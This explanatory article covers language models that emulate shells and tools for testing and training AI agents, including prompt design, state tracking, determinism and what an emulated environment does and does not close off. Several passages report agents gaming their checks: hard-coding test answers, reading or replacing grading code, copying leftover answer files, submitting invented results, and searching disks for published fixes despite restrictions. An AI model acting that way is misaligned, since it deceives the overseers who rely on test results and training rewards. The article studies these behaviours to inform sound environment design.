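# Language models that imitate computers and tools for testing and training AI agents

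## Why use a language model in place of a real computer

A language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by issuing a command, reading the reply and choosing the next command. Ordinarily, real software produces the replies. For example, a file listing comes from a disk and an account balance comes from a database. Some developers now use a second language model instead, which reads the agent's command and writes what a real system might have returned. The second model is called an emulator, and the computer that exists only in its replies is called an emulated environment.

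Developers use emulated environments to test how an agent behaves before giving it access to real accounts, and to train agents through many practice attempts. Using a language model to emulate the computer saves engineering work. It may also affect an older problem. Agents find ways to score well that their designers never intended, and they can find many on a real computer. It is unclear whether using a language model instead removes those ways or replaces them with new ones.

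### Agent, environment and reward

*OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives "Send emails to the participants of the meeting today" as an example of an office task for an agent. The agent opens the calendar application and looks up the day's events. If the calendar lists a two o'clock meeting with Bob and Tom, the agent switches to the email application, sends each of them a message, reads the confirmations and submits the task as finished.

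Each command in this sequence is an action, and the text it returns is an observation. The environment is everything that receives actions and returns observations. In OfficeBench, it is a container, a small Linux system isolated from the rest of the machine, which stores emails and calendar entries as ordinary files. The contents of those files are the environment's state, the facts that determine what later commands return. When the agent has finished, Wang and colleagues save the whole file system and run a checking program over it.

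*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gives a ten-line version of the loop that drives such an agent. An ordinary program keeps a history, which begins with the task, and sends it to the model. If the model's response contains a command, the program executes the command, adds the output to the history and sends the longer history back. If the response contains no command, the program treats it as the final answer. Only the step that executes the command interacts with the outside world, and an emulator replaces only that step.

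The result of the final check can serve as a test score or, in reinforcement learning, as a reward, which is a number that training tries to raise. The agent attempts a task many times, and training adjusts the model to make the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. This changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Training relies only on the reward, so if the checking program accepts two empty messages to Bob and Tom, the agent is rewarded for sending empty messages.

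### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, from the boat-racing video game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, not the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

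*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build large programs, showing them one set of tests and holding back another. One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through the real compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

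Researchers usually call specification gaming reward hacking when it earns an agent high reward in training or a high score in a test. The evaluation organisation METR reports a good deal of it by OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism needed to time the program accurately. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success.

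METR contrasts o3 with the Coast Runners boat agent, which had no general knowledge of races and could not have known what its designers wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On a different task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Access to the scoring function may have mattered more. Reward hacking was over 43 times more common in a group of tasks where o3 could read the entire scoring function than in METR's broader collection, where it appeared in 0.7% of runs. METR cautions that the first group may also have been harder, and that the software around the model differed.

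The problem has persisted since o3. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that, as of September 2026, agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check them or attack the tests directly, sometimes while citing the instruction not to do so.

### Board games and Linux machines

A board game is a closed environment. Its designer sets every legal move, the effect of each move and the condition for winning. In chess, for example, players choose their moves, but no move can change the rule for checkmate.

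Specification gaming can still happen in a closed environment of this kind. The Coast Runners boat had only the game's own controls, and the faulty reward was part of the game. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulated physics. But a closed environment does limit where an agent can look for flaws to exploit. The designer has a finite set of rules to examine, and the agent cannot reach the program that computes the reward.

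A Linux machine is an open environment, meaning that nobody has listed everything an agent can do there. An agent with a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, can edit files, change settings, install software, read other programs' data and often reach the internet. Even chess becomes open on such a machine if the agent can overwrite the file that stores the position. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites work by Palisade Research that found behaviour resembling specification gaming in reasoning models playing chess as agents.

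Thaman's tests show that ordinary files in a task's environment can give an agent a way to cheat. One task asked an agent to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands to do honestly. In one run, o3 used two commands to list the contents of the task folder and copy the answers from a file left there for the grader. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file.

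Designers can close such routes once they know about them. After Thaman removed the grader's folder, o3 solved the log task honestly, and simple measures like this cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a test made of real software repairs. It judged that in 63% of its successful repairs, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a published fix instead of working one out. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

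Gui went further and tried to block every route to the answers. The agents worked on 20 hard problems from large open-source projects, in a container with no network, no permission to write, and no trace of the later versions in which the answers appear. Nearly every model still searched for the answers. Typically an agent first made an honest attempt. When that stalled, it searched the project's history for a future fix, then the raw storage underneath the history, and then the whole disk, including installed packages, temporary folders and the place where the container would keep passwords. No agent got past the container's restrictions, so the results count attempts and not successes, but they show how much of a computer a designer has to secure. Emulation offers a different remedy, since an emulator has no real disk and therefore no forgotten answer file, unless it invents one when the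 agent searches.

### The practical case for emulation

People who build emulators mostly give more practical reasons. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) call building real environments "heavy" and "brittle". They observe that agents do well on hard problems in tidy settings, such as mathematics competitions, but badly on easy jobs in messy settings, such as office routines. They propose training agents in many different settings, but each new setting needs its own tools, data and scoring code. Wang and colleagues estimate that OSWorld, an earlier test in which agents operate a desktop computer, took around 1,800 hours of human work.

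Connecting an agent to existing services can be difficult. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), easily accessible services often only let a program look things up, while more complex ones have problems with deployment, logins and reliability. *ParaAgent* (2026) rejects live services for training because of cost, instability and privacy. Its tool collection has 50,011 interfaces in 52 categories, and getting accounts, test data and permission for all of them would probably be impractical.

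Another reason is that some actions on a real computer can't be undone. The office task is harmless once, but an agent in training might attempt it thousands of times, and on a live mail server Bob and Tom would receive every message. Repeated payments or deletions would be worse. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model trained specifically to act as an emulator, lists irreversible operations among the cases where real execution is infeasible, along with private company systems and software that has no public version. An emulator can work from a description of a tool, even if the tool is unavailable or hasn't been built yet.

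The Qwen Team stresses the control its emulator gives designers and denies that saving money is the point. A designer can instruct the emulator, in plain language, to behave like a machine with 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large software package downloads normally and then fails to unpack. An agent can practise on rare faults like this one without anyone having to engineer them. The team's method partly supports its claim about money, because the emulator learned from more than ten million recorded interactions, many of them from containers, terminals and Android machines that the team had to set up and run.

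*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* describes language model emulators as scalable but unreliable, because they tend to invent facts and lose track of the state. It converts real tools into small executable programs instead. Both complaints date back to the first week that large numbers of people tried using a language model to imitate a computer.

### The ChatGPT terminal of December 2022

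OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022. On 3 December, Jonas Degrave, a research scientist at DeepMind, followed up a tip from Frederic Besse and asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal. Ars Technica's *No Linux?* (2022) recounts that before he typed any commands, he told it to reply only with what the terminal would show, without explanations, and to treat anything in curly brackets as an ordinary remark from him.

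ChatGPT listed plausible folders, and when Degrave created a file, it later gave back the text he had put there. It answered 33 for a one-line Python program that multiplied six by five and added three. Ars Technica repeated the experiment on the Monday, installed imaginary software, and connected to an imaginary text adventure in which ChatGPT correctly tracked a troll's injuries. According to the article, ChatGPT could do this because its training text probably included manuals, forum posts and records of real terminal sessions, and because each new request carried the whole conversation so far, including the text of Degrave's "file".

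Willison (2022), in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, called the results "surprisingly realistic" but noted that the replies from an imagined online service were hallucinated. Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* (2022) noted that when Degrave asked for the current version number of a software project on the internet, the answer dated from the previous summer. It concluded that ChatGPT was drawing on its training and had no internet connection. Maddison, in *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine*, warned that the chatbot's answers could as easily be nonsense as fact. Degrave had remarked that a slow program for finding the first ten prime numbers took 30 seconds on his laptop and about 10 in ChatGPT. The difference is less impressive than it looks because ChatGPT did not run the program, and the first ten primes are easy to write down from memory.

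Some readers suspected that Degrave had shown only the best replies. Others tried it themselves and got mixed results. One user had ChatGPT "compile" and "run" a short C program, changed the program's text with another command, and got the correct new output. The same user then stored the letters A, X, T and H in four files named a, b, c and d. ChatGPT correctly printed the four letters in alphabetical order. When the user asked for the files again in a different sequence, with some repeated, the reply included the letters B, C and D, which matched the files' names but were not in any of the files. The user then asked for that last list sorted, and ChatGPT sorted the wrong letters.

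## How a language model stands in for a shell or a tool

When ChatGPT sorted the wrong letters, it had only the conversation to work from and no files to check. Newer emulators mostly work the same way, but with longer prompts. Some also have special training or a separate record of the simulated system's state.

### One emulated step

Suppose the agent in the office task asks the calendar application for today's events. In OfficeBench's container, a program would open the calendar file. Li and colleagues replaced that program with o4-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI. Their paper includes the prompt they used, a template that a short program fills in before each step. It lists the application the agent has open, the commands each application accepts, data from the task's files, the task itself, the earlier actions and, last, the new action.

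The template requires o4-mini to check first whether the new action is on the list of accepted commands. If it isn't, the response must report a failure. If it is, o4-mini writes what the calendar application would have returned, without opening the application. The response has two fields: a true-or-false value for success and a text observation.

Li and colleagues stress that an emulator can work without the real data. In one of their examples, an agent working for an airline looked up the account of a customer, Nina Cho. The sample conversation in the emulator's prompt did not include such a lookup. The emulator reasoned that it should use the reservation details it already had and fill the other fields with plausible data. It returned an email address, a street address, a date of birth and a stored credit card. The agent could not tell which fields came from the prompt and which the emulator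 had made up. All the fields became part of the history, and later responses had to agree with them.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* puts the step into a formula:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\; o_{\le t},\; a_{\le t})$$

Here $t$ numbers the turns, and $c$ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The observations through turn $t$ are $o_{\le t}$, and the actions through turn $t$ are $a_{\le t}$, the last of which is the command awaiting a response. The language model is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's prediction of the next observation is $\hat{o}_{t+1}$, and $o_{t+1}$ is what the real system returned.

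A real machine works differently. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, describe it like this:

$$(s_{t+1},\; o_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\; a_t)$$

The machine takes its current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, and produces a new state and an observation. The symbol $\sim$ allows for some randomness. This formula omits the history because the disk already contains its effects. The emulator's formula uses the history instead of a state. In an emulated session, the earlier observations are the emulator's own predictions, so a mistake at turn 3 becomes part of the input at turn 4.

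Some emulators write out their reasoning before they answer, whereas a real machine would run the command. In one session from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the agent tried to fetch data from a web server on its own machine and pass the result to a program that formats JSON, a common data format. The emulator reasoned that the server had never started because its software was missing, so the fetch would fail silently, and the formatter would receive empty input and print a particular error. In another session, the agent asked for the size of a file whose contents had appeared several turns earlier. The emulator spelled out the contents character by character, including the invisible line breaks, and correctly arrived at 53 bytes.

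### The five parts of a terminal prompt

At the start of a session, most of an emulator's information about its imaginary machine comes from $c$. *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes an example of $c$ for a Linux terminal, divided into five parts.

The *task description* gives the model the role of a precise terminal simulator and general rules for tracking side effects, handling errors and formatting output. The *action space* defines what the agent can send. Here it sends keystrokes, each with a waiting time, so the emulator must handle text editors, half-typed commands and Control-C. The *initial state* describes the machine before the first command: Ubuntu 22.04, a list of installed packages and their versions, 16 gigabytes of memory, a 64-gigabyte disk with 41 gigabytes free, and a working folder called /workspace.

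The *demonstrations* are sample turns. In one pair, the agent starts downloading a code repository and then waits three seconds without pressing a key, while progress messages fill the screen. The emulator has to imitate the passing of time as well as the effects of commands.

The last part, the *simulation instruction*, holds any special conditions, such as the installation that runs out of disk space. There, the designer specifies that installing PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, fails with the exact error "No space left on device". The designer also specifies that one later command should show the partly downloaded package still in the installer's cache, and another should show the temporary folder completely full.

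On a real machine, a full disk would affect every program that tried to write to it. The emulator has no disk, so the designer has to describe the effects that matter for the exercise and rely on the model for the rest. A real disk would also have only one amount of free space, while the example gives two, 41 gigabytes in the initial state and 2 in the instruction. The emulator has to work out that the instruction takes priority.

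For terminals, the first two parts and the demonstrations stay the same from session to session, while the initial state and the instruction change. The Qwen Team used an AI agent to write the templates. The agent drafted a prompt, then went through ten rounds of testing it on recorded sessions, examining the errors and revising it. Twelve parallel runs produced twelve templates, from about 30 to about 1,100 lines long, and human reviewers approved the final versions.

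A prompt can also be very short. In the example on its page for the smaller of the two released models, Qwen tells the model in two sentences that it is simulating a Linux terminal, then asks it to list the files in a project folder. The prompt doesn't describe the project, so the model has to invent the files.

### A file that exists only in the history

Four commands are enough to show what an emulator has to keep track of:

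```
echo "milk" > list.txt
echo "eggs" >> list.txt
mv list.txt /tmp/list.txt
cat /tmp/list.txt
```

On a real machine, the first command creates a file containing the word "milk", the second adds a line with "eggs", and the third moves the file to the temporary folder. These three commands print nothing. The fourth reads the file and prints both words.

When the emulator reaches the fourth command, its history contains three commands and three empty responses, and the two words don't appear together anywhere. To give the agent exactly what a real machine would have printed, the emulator has to infer that the file in /tmp is the old list.txt, and that the double arrow added a line where a single arrow would have replaced the contents.

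If the emulator fails to account for the move, it may answer that /tmp/list.txt does not exist. A sensible agent would then look in the original location, and the emulator might repeat its mistake by printing "milk" and "eggs" from there. The history now contains two outputs implying that the file never moved, and one command that moved it but printed nothing. Later responses could follow either version, and there is no disk to check. A judge that scores the agent from the same history could make the same mistake.

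*EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of emulators, divides the work of an emulator that has only the history into three steps: reconstructing the current state, predicting how the action changes it, and writing the output. Software with a disk can skip the reconstruction. The paper also defines a "belief state", $b_t(s) = \Pr(S_t = s \mid h_t)$, the probability that the machine is in state $s$ given the history $h_t$. The history leaves only one reasonable possibility for the shopping list, but a great many for a folder that nobody has opened. When the agent first looks inside the folder, the emulator has to pick one possibility and keep to it from then on.

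In *Chatbots in a Honeypot World*, McKee and Noever (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could serve as a honeypot, a decoy computer that lets defenders watch an attacker at work. They had it create a small Python program, add a second line and run the result, and it printed both lines of output. In an imitation of Windows, they created a file and moved it to another folder. The file disappeared from the first folder's listing and appeared in the second's.

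ChatGPT got smaller details wrong. The command that created the Python program should have printed nothing, but ChatGPT printed the name of a folder, which wasn't the one the session had started in. It listed another file as 27 bytes long and then displayed about 200 characters of contents.

McKee and Noever told ChatGPT, which was imitating a Windows machine, to delete every file in a folder. ChatGPT dropped the role, replied that it couldn't execute the command, and warned that deleted files are hard to recover. The next listing still showed an empty folder, whereas on a real system the files would remain after a refused deletion. There were no real files behind ChatGPT's listing, and the delete command in the history apparently influenced it more than the refusal did.

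The length of the session history also matters. McKee and Noever put ChatGPT's memory at about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or roughly 5,600 words. In a longer session, the operator would have to repeat the instructions. The Qwen Team's emulator can read 256,000 tokens during part of its training, which allows much longer sessions, but it still has to find the command that moved a given file.

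### Where the state can be kept

Emulators differ mainly in where they keep the state and in how much of the work they leave to the language model.

| Kind of environment | Where the state is | What writes the response | What updates the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real software | Disk, memory or database | A program | The same program |
| Prompted general model | Prompt and history | A general-purpose model | Nothing: the model infers the state again at each step |
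| Trained emulator | Prompt and history | A model trained on recorded sessions | Nothing: the model infers the state again at each step |
| Model with stored state | A separate record | A language model | A program, using changes the model proposes |

Prompting a general model takes the least work. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build 100 workplace scenarios, including emergency triage, customs processing and hotel pricing. Each scenario has a system prompt, a list of tools, a starting state in a structured format, and a description of what each part of the state means. The description might include a rule that the remaining inventory falls after each booking. The paper's formula includes a state $s_t$, as it would for a real machine, but the model maintains this state implicitly in its context window, and no program updates the inventory.

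A well-specified starting state guides the model, but the model can still depart from it. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the emulator, it added two empty rooms to an emergency department. The agent put a patient in one of them and failed the task, which required using the room that another patient had just left. In a second scenario, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable database specialist out of a staff list, so the agent assigned the job to a manager.

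Their third example is more debatable. An agent tried to authorise the return of a product delivered in November 2023, with a 30-day return window. GPT-5.2 compared the delivery date with the current date, in 2026, and rejected the return. Hu and colleagues count this as an invented rule because the scenario did not call for a date check, though a real returns system might well have done the same. General knowledge helps a model fill gaps sensibly, but it can also lead the model to enforce rules that the designer left out on purpose.

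### Training an emulator on recorded sessions

The Qwen Team kept the state in the history and tried to make the model better at reading it. The team recorded agents on its own machines, collected public material such as terminal recordings and tool logs, and reused sessions from its earlier work on agents. It removed the agents' private reasoning and kept only the actions and observations. Any turn in a recording can then serve as a training example, in which the model reads everything up to and including an action and predicts the response.

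In the first stage, continual pre-training, the model learns to predict real responses one token at a time, without reasoning in between. The training data also includes specialist texts on law, medicine, finance and industrial control, because imitating a hospital's records system, for example, requires some medical knowledge.

Many recorded responses teach very little because they mostly repeat the request. To find them, the team compared the set of words in each action, $W_{act}$, with the set in the response, $W_{obs}$. One of its four measures is novelty, the share of the response's words that are absent from the action:

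$$\text{Nov} = \frac{|W_{obs} \setminus W_{act}|}{|W_{obs}|}$$

When a command reads a file, most of the words in the response are new, and the model learns from the whole response. When a tool echoes its input, the model learns from only 5% of the tokens. The rest stay in its context because later turns may depend on them.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to reason before it answers. For each of 10,250 exercises, a general reasoning model produced three attempts with the reasoning written out. A separate language model chose the best attempt, and the team discarded it if it scored below a minimum. That left 7,094 examples, including 1,580 terminal sessions. The team also varied the prompt templates at random so that the emulator would not depend on one wording.

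The last stage is reinforcement learning, which uses a pool of 92,308 exercises, over a third of them from terminals. The emulator predicts one observation, and a judge compares it with the recorded one and scores it from one to five on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The average, multiplied by five, gives a reward between 5 and 25. For some exercises, a checking program also awards either 0 or 25. The team weighted the judge and the programs nine to one. Persuasive text doesn't affect the programs' scores, which mattered because the emulator had started inserting praise for its own output.

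The team tried simpler rewards first. In one version, the judge decided whether an observation could have come from a real machine, but the model barely improved. When a prediction is nearly identical to the real output, the judge's choice between them is close to a guess, so the reward provides no useful training signal. The team also tried using several turns of the same session as separate exercises. These exercises shared most of their text and training quickly collapsed, so the team took only one turn from each session.

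The judge's instructions for terminals require an exact match with the recording only when the session itself determines the result, as with the shopping list. For times, process numbers, and files and software that were on the machine before the session began, the prediction only needs the right format and plausible content. A stricter rule would penalize the emulator for errors it had no way to avoid, such as getting the contents of an unseen file wrong. This leniency also means training rewards convincing inventions, so if an agent opens a file that nobody has mentioned, a well-trained emulator will often make one up.

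The emulator also trains on histories in which every earlier observation came from a real system, whereas in an emulated session it continues from its own earlier responses, including any mistakes. In describing the three stages, the team doesn't mention any practice at recovering from such mistakes.

### Keeping the state outside the history

Long and colleagues instead store the state separately. Their system, Trace2Env, is meant for cases where the original software is unavailable but logs of its use survive. A language model first turns the logs into a "worldbook", a reference work on how the software behaves. It lists the possible actions, the kinds of state that can change, and rules that seem to hold across sessions, with recorded examples as evidence. For the terminal, 20 logged sessions with 334 turns yielded a worldbook with 15 actions and 29 kinds of state.

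During a session, a program keeps the current state and a log of earlier turns. Suppose the agent deletes report.txt. The emulator reads these records and the worldbook, then proposes the text to show the agent and a list of changes to the state. Here the text is empty and the change is that report.txt no longer exists. The program tries the change on a copy of the state, checks it against the worldbook's rules, and accepts or rejects it. If the agent tries to read report.txt many turns later, the emulator can look up the deletion in the state and doesn't have to search the log for it.

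Long and colleagues give an example from a text game set in a house. The agent was carrying a box of tissues and used the command "put", which the game does not support. An emulator working from a prompt alone accepted the command, and all its later responses were consistent with the box having been put down. Trace2Env responded that nothing had happened and kept the box in the agent's inventory. The agent checked the inventory, asked for help, and found that the right command was "move".

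The program can reject a change to the stored record that breaks a known rule, but the language model still decides which changes to propose. If it proposed none for the command that moves the shopping list, the record would keep the file in its old place, and every later response that relied on the record would be wrong. The record is also incomplete by design. The emulator treats a file missing from it as unknown rather than absent, because old logs can't show what exists in a new session. Trace2Env labels what it retrieves to try to stop facts from leaking between sessions. For example, it may use an old file listing as a guide to the format and ignore the file names.

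*EnvSimBench* tests how well a language model can imitate a tool for a single call. Before each call, it gives the model the correct stored state and the tool's program code. The model predicts the tool's response and the list of changes to the state, and the benchmark compares both with the result of running the code. Each question starts from a correct state, so an error can't affect the next question. However, the benchmark needs working software to supply the answers, and a developer who has working software has less reason to emulate it.

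### Emulated tools in developers' software

Toolkits now let developers emulate a tool with a few lines of configuration. Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, the documentation for one such toolkit, begins with the example of a weather service. The developer writes a function with a name, a one-line description and a city name as its input. A separate definition says that the response must contain a temperature in Fahrenheit and a description of the conditions. The body of the function is empty, and the toolkit would not run any code put there. When the agent asks for the weather in Seattle, a language model receives these definitions and makes up a response in the required form.

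Tools that act on the same thing need a shared state. The documentation gives the example of a heating controller and a room sensor, with a plain-language description of the starting state in which the room is at 68 degrees and 45% humidity, and the heating and cooling are both turned off. If the developer links the two tools, the model receives the earlier calls to both and can report a warmer room after the agent turns on the heat. Otherwise, each tool has its own context.

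Strands Agents stores the starting description and a log of calls as state, so the model still has to work out the present temperature. By default the log holds 20 calls and drops the oldest when it is full, but the starting description stays in every prompt. In a long test, the call that turned on the heating would eventually drop out of the log, while the statement that the heating is off would remain. The sensor might then report a cold room. Developers who know about the limit can avoid this by raising it.

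Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) mixes emulated responses with fixed ones. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes a layer that intercepts each tool call before the tool runs. The layer first checks for a response the developer wrote in advance. For example, a developer can make a payment tool always return "Payment declined" or make an inventory tool fail 20% of the time. If no prepared response applies, a language model writes the response.

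To keep those responses consistent, the model first looks for connections between all the agent's tools, such as an order number that one tool creates and another needs. ADK then records the numbers created during the session. If the agent asks about an order it never placed, the emulator should return a "not found" error. The developer can also supply a snapshot of a real database or records of earlier runs, so product names and prices match the actual business.

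The documentation describes the feature, which is still experimental, as a source of "controlled, deterministic responses", which is true of the prepared responses. The language model's responses may still differ between runs of the same test, because the random seed that a developer can fix controls when injected failures occur, not what the model writes.

ADK emulates only the tools that the developer lists, and any other tool runs normally. If a developer lists the tools that create and cancel orders but leaves out the one that notifies customers, the agent will manage simulated orders but send customers real messages about them.

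## What is closed and what stays open in an emulated computer

Even if a developer emulated every tool, including the one that notifies customers, calling the result a closed environment could mean three different things:

- The agent's actions have no effects outside the session.
- The rules that turn actions into results are fixed, and a designer can inspect them.
- The agent can obtain reward only in the ways its designer intended.

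Chess against a simple chess program has no outside effects, runs on rules that people can read, and gives only the rewards its designers intended. An emulated computer can have no outside effects and still run on rules that nobody can read, or give rewards that nobody intended.

This division is original but builds on published distinctions. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume an agent can't alter its own task specification, an assumption that holds in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates environments whose rules are program code from those whose rules are a neural network's parameters. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering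 with the information that function receives.

### Deleting files that don't exist

Suppose an agent in an emulated shell types a command that deletes every file in a folder. The argument that no real file disappears has four premises:

1. Every action the agent takes goes to the emulator and nowhere else.
2. The emulator produces only text.
3. The emulator has no tools of its own.
4. No program or person carries out what the text describes.

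If all four hold, the deletion changes only the record of the session. The same is true of any other command, however destructive, whether or not the emulator is accurate.

Each premise can fail, though. ADK mixes emulated and real tools, so some actions never reach the emulator. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a dataset that also mixed the two, with emulated tools for some tasks and a real Python interpreter for reasoning problems. The interpreter runs whatever code the agent writes, so it needs the same isolation as any other container.

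A developer might also let the emulator search the web, perhaps to make its weather reports accurate. The search terms would then depend on what the agent typed, so the agent could send text to the outside world through the emulator.

Programs often process an emulator's output. In Trace2Env, for example, a program applies the emulator's proposed changes to a stored record. This is harmless while only that session uses the record, but it would not be if the program wrote to a company's live database.

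Finally, the emulator runs on a real computer, and ordinary software carries text to and from it. A bug in that software could in principle turn text into an action. Everitt and colleagues mention a precedent in some versions of Super Mario, where a particular sequence of moves makes the game execute arbitrary code. Such a bug would give an agent far less opportunity to run code than a real shell, which executes code as its normal function.

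### Habits that outlast the session

Training in an emulated environment changes the agent's policy, which is its one lasting effect and the reason for doing it. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes an emulated weather service that reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle. The report may be false, but that matters less than whether the agent learns to pick the right tool, supply the right city and date, and give an answer that agrees with the report. The developer then uses the trained agent with real tools and expects these habits to carry over.

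Bad behaviour can carry over as well. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model learned reward hacking when just 1% of the example transcripts used to train it contained the behaviour. Later reinforcement learning made reward hacking more common and spread it to other kinds of task. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

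*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that models that learned reward hacking in one training environment became more misaligned on separate tests, and that training in a version of the environment that was harder to hack reduced the effect. These experiments concern reward hacking in general, not emulated tools. But if an agent can learn to hack rewards in an emulated shell, there is little reason to expect it to do so only there.

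A designer can attach consequences to emulated actions through the reward. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a task about repairing a database forbids rebooting the system. An agent that breaks such a rule receives no reward for the whole attempt, even though there was no real system to reboot. This works only for actions the designer thought to forbid. If no rule mentions deleting files, an agent may learn to delete them carelessly and later destroy files on a real disk.

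### Repeatable responses

Fixed rules are easiest to see in a small game. Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. On a board of 20 squares, one agent, one diamond and three rocks can be arranged in 310,080 ways if no two share a square. Each arrangement allows four possible moves, so a table of about 1.2 million rows would give the result of every move, and a computer could check them all.

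An emulator's rules are fixed in the sense that its weights don't change during a session. Given a prompt, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, and a sampling procedure chooses one. If the developer fixes the random seed, or sets the "temperature" to zero so that the most probable token is always chosen, the same commands should in theory always produce the same session.

In practice, language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in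 "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can matter. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several people's requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines changed the arithmetic to keep the order the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

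Outputs can also vary for reasons other than server load. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic when the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and initial sampler state always produce exactly the same scores for every possible next token, down to the last bit. Qin, Du and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Some configurations passed every test with one small model, but with another model all four failed some comparisons in every category, including when the server split a prompt into pieces or reused stored work from an earlier request. Their own system, also called Vosti and partly verified by mathematical proof, produced matching scores in all 5,488 comparisons. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token, but in a long session one changed token can give a file a different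 name, and every later response must stay consistent with that name.

Inconsistent responses can also disrupt training. Lyu and colleagues explain that if an agent makes the same tool call in the same situation and gets different responses, training may push the policy towards that call in one attempt and away from it in another. Their emulator therefore keeps a list of earlier calls and responses for each task, about 30 entries on average, and reuses a response when a new call means the same thing as an earlier one.

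The list partly restores rules that a designer can read, but its entries record only the tool and its inputs, not the state. If the list were followed literally, an agent that read a file, edited it and read it again would get the old contents both times.

### Rules that nobody can list

An environment can be repeatable even if a designer can't inspect its rules. An emulator running on Vosti would repeat itself perfectly, but its developer would have to run a command to find out how the emulator responds. By contrast, Frozen Lake, a small grid game that Li, Jin and colleagues cite, has slippery ice that sometimes sends the player to the wrong square. The same move can have different results, but a designer can write down every possible result and its probability.

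Trying every command is impossible because an emulator responds to any text, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 lowercase letters alone. A real shell also accepts any text, but each program's source code specifies how it treats its inputs, including those nobody has tried. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds that when an environment is executable code, its state can be inspected directly and the result of an action can be checked by running code, without relying on a judgement in words.

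Anyone who has an emulator's model can inspect its weights, but can't read them as a list of rules. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes the inside of these systems as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" and writes that nobody knows in precise terms why a model chooses one word over another. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher who studies the insides of models dismisses the field's earlier pursuit of near-complete understanding as useless but praises simpler techniques that answer narrower questions. Those techniques might reveal a particular bias in an emulator, but they wouldn't produce a list of its rules.

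The prompt is readable, and a designer can write rules in it. The model may still add to them, as GPT-5.2 did when it put two extra rooms in the emergency department.

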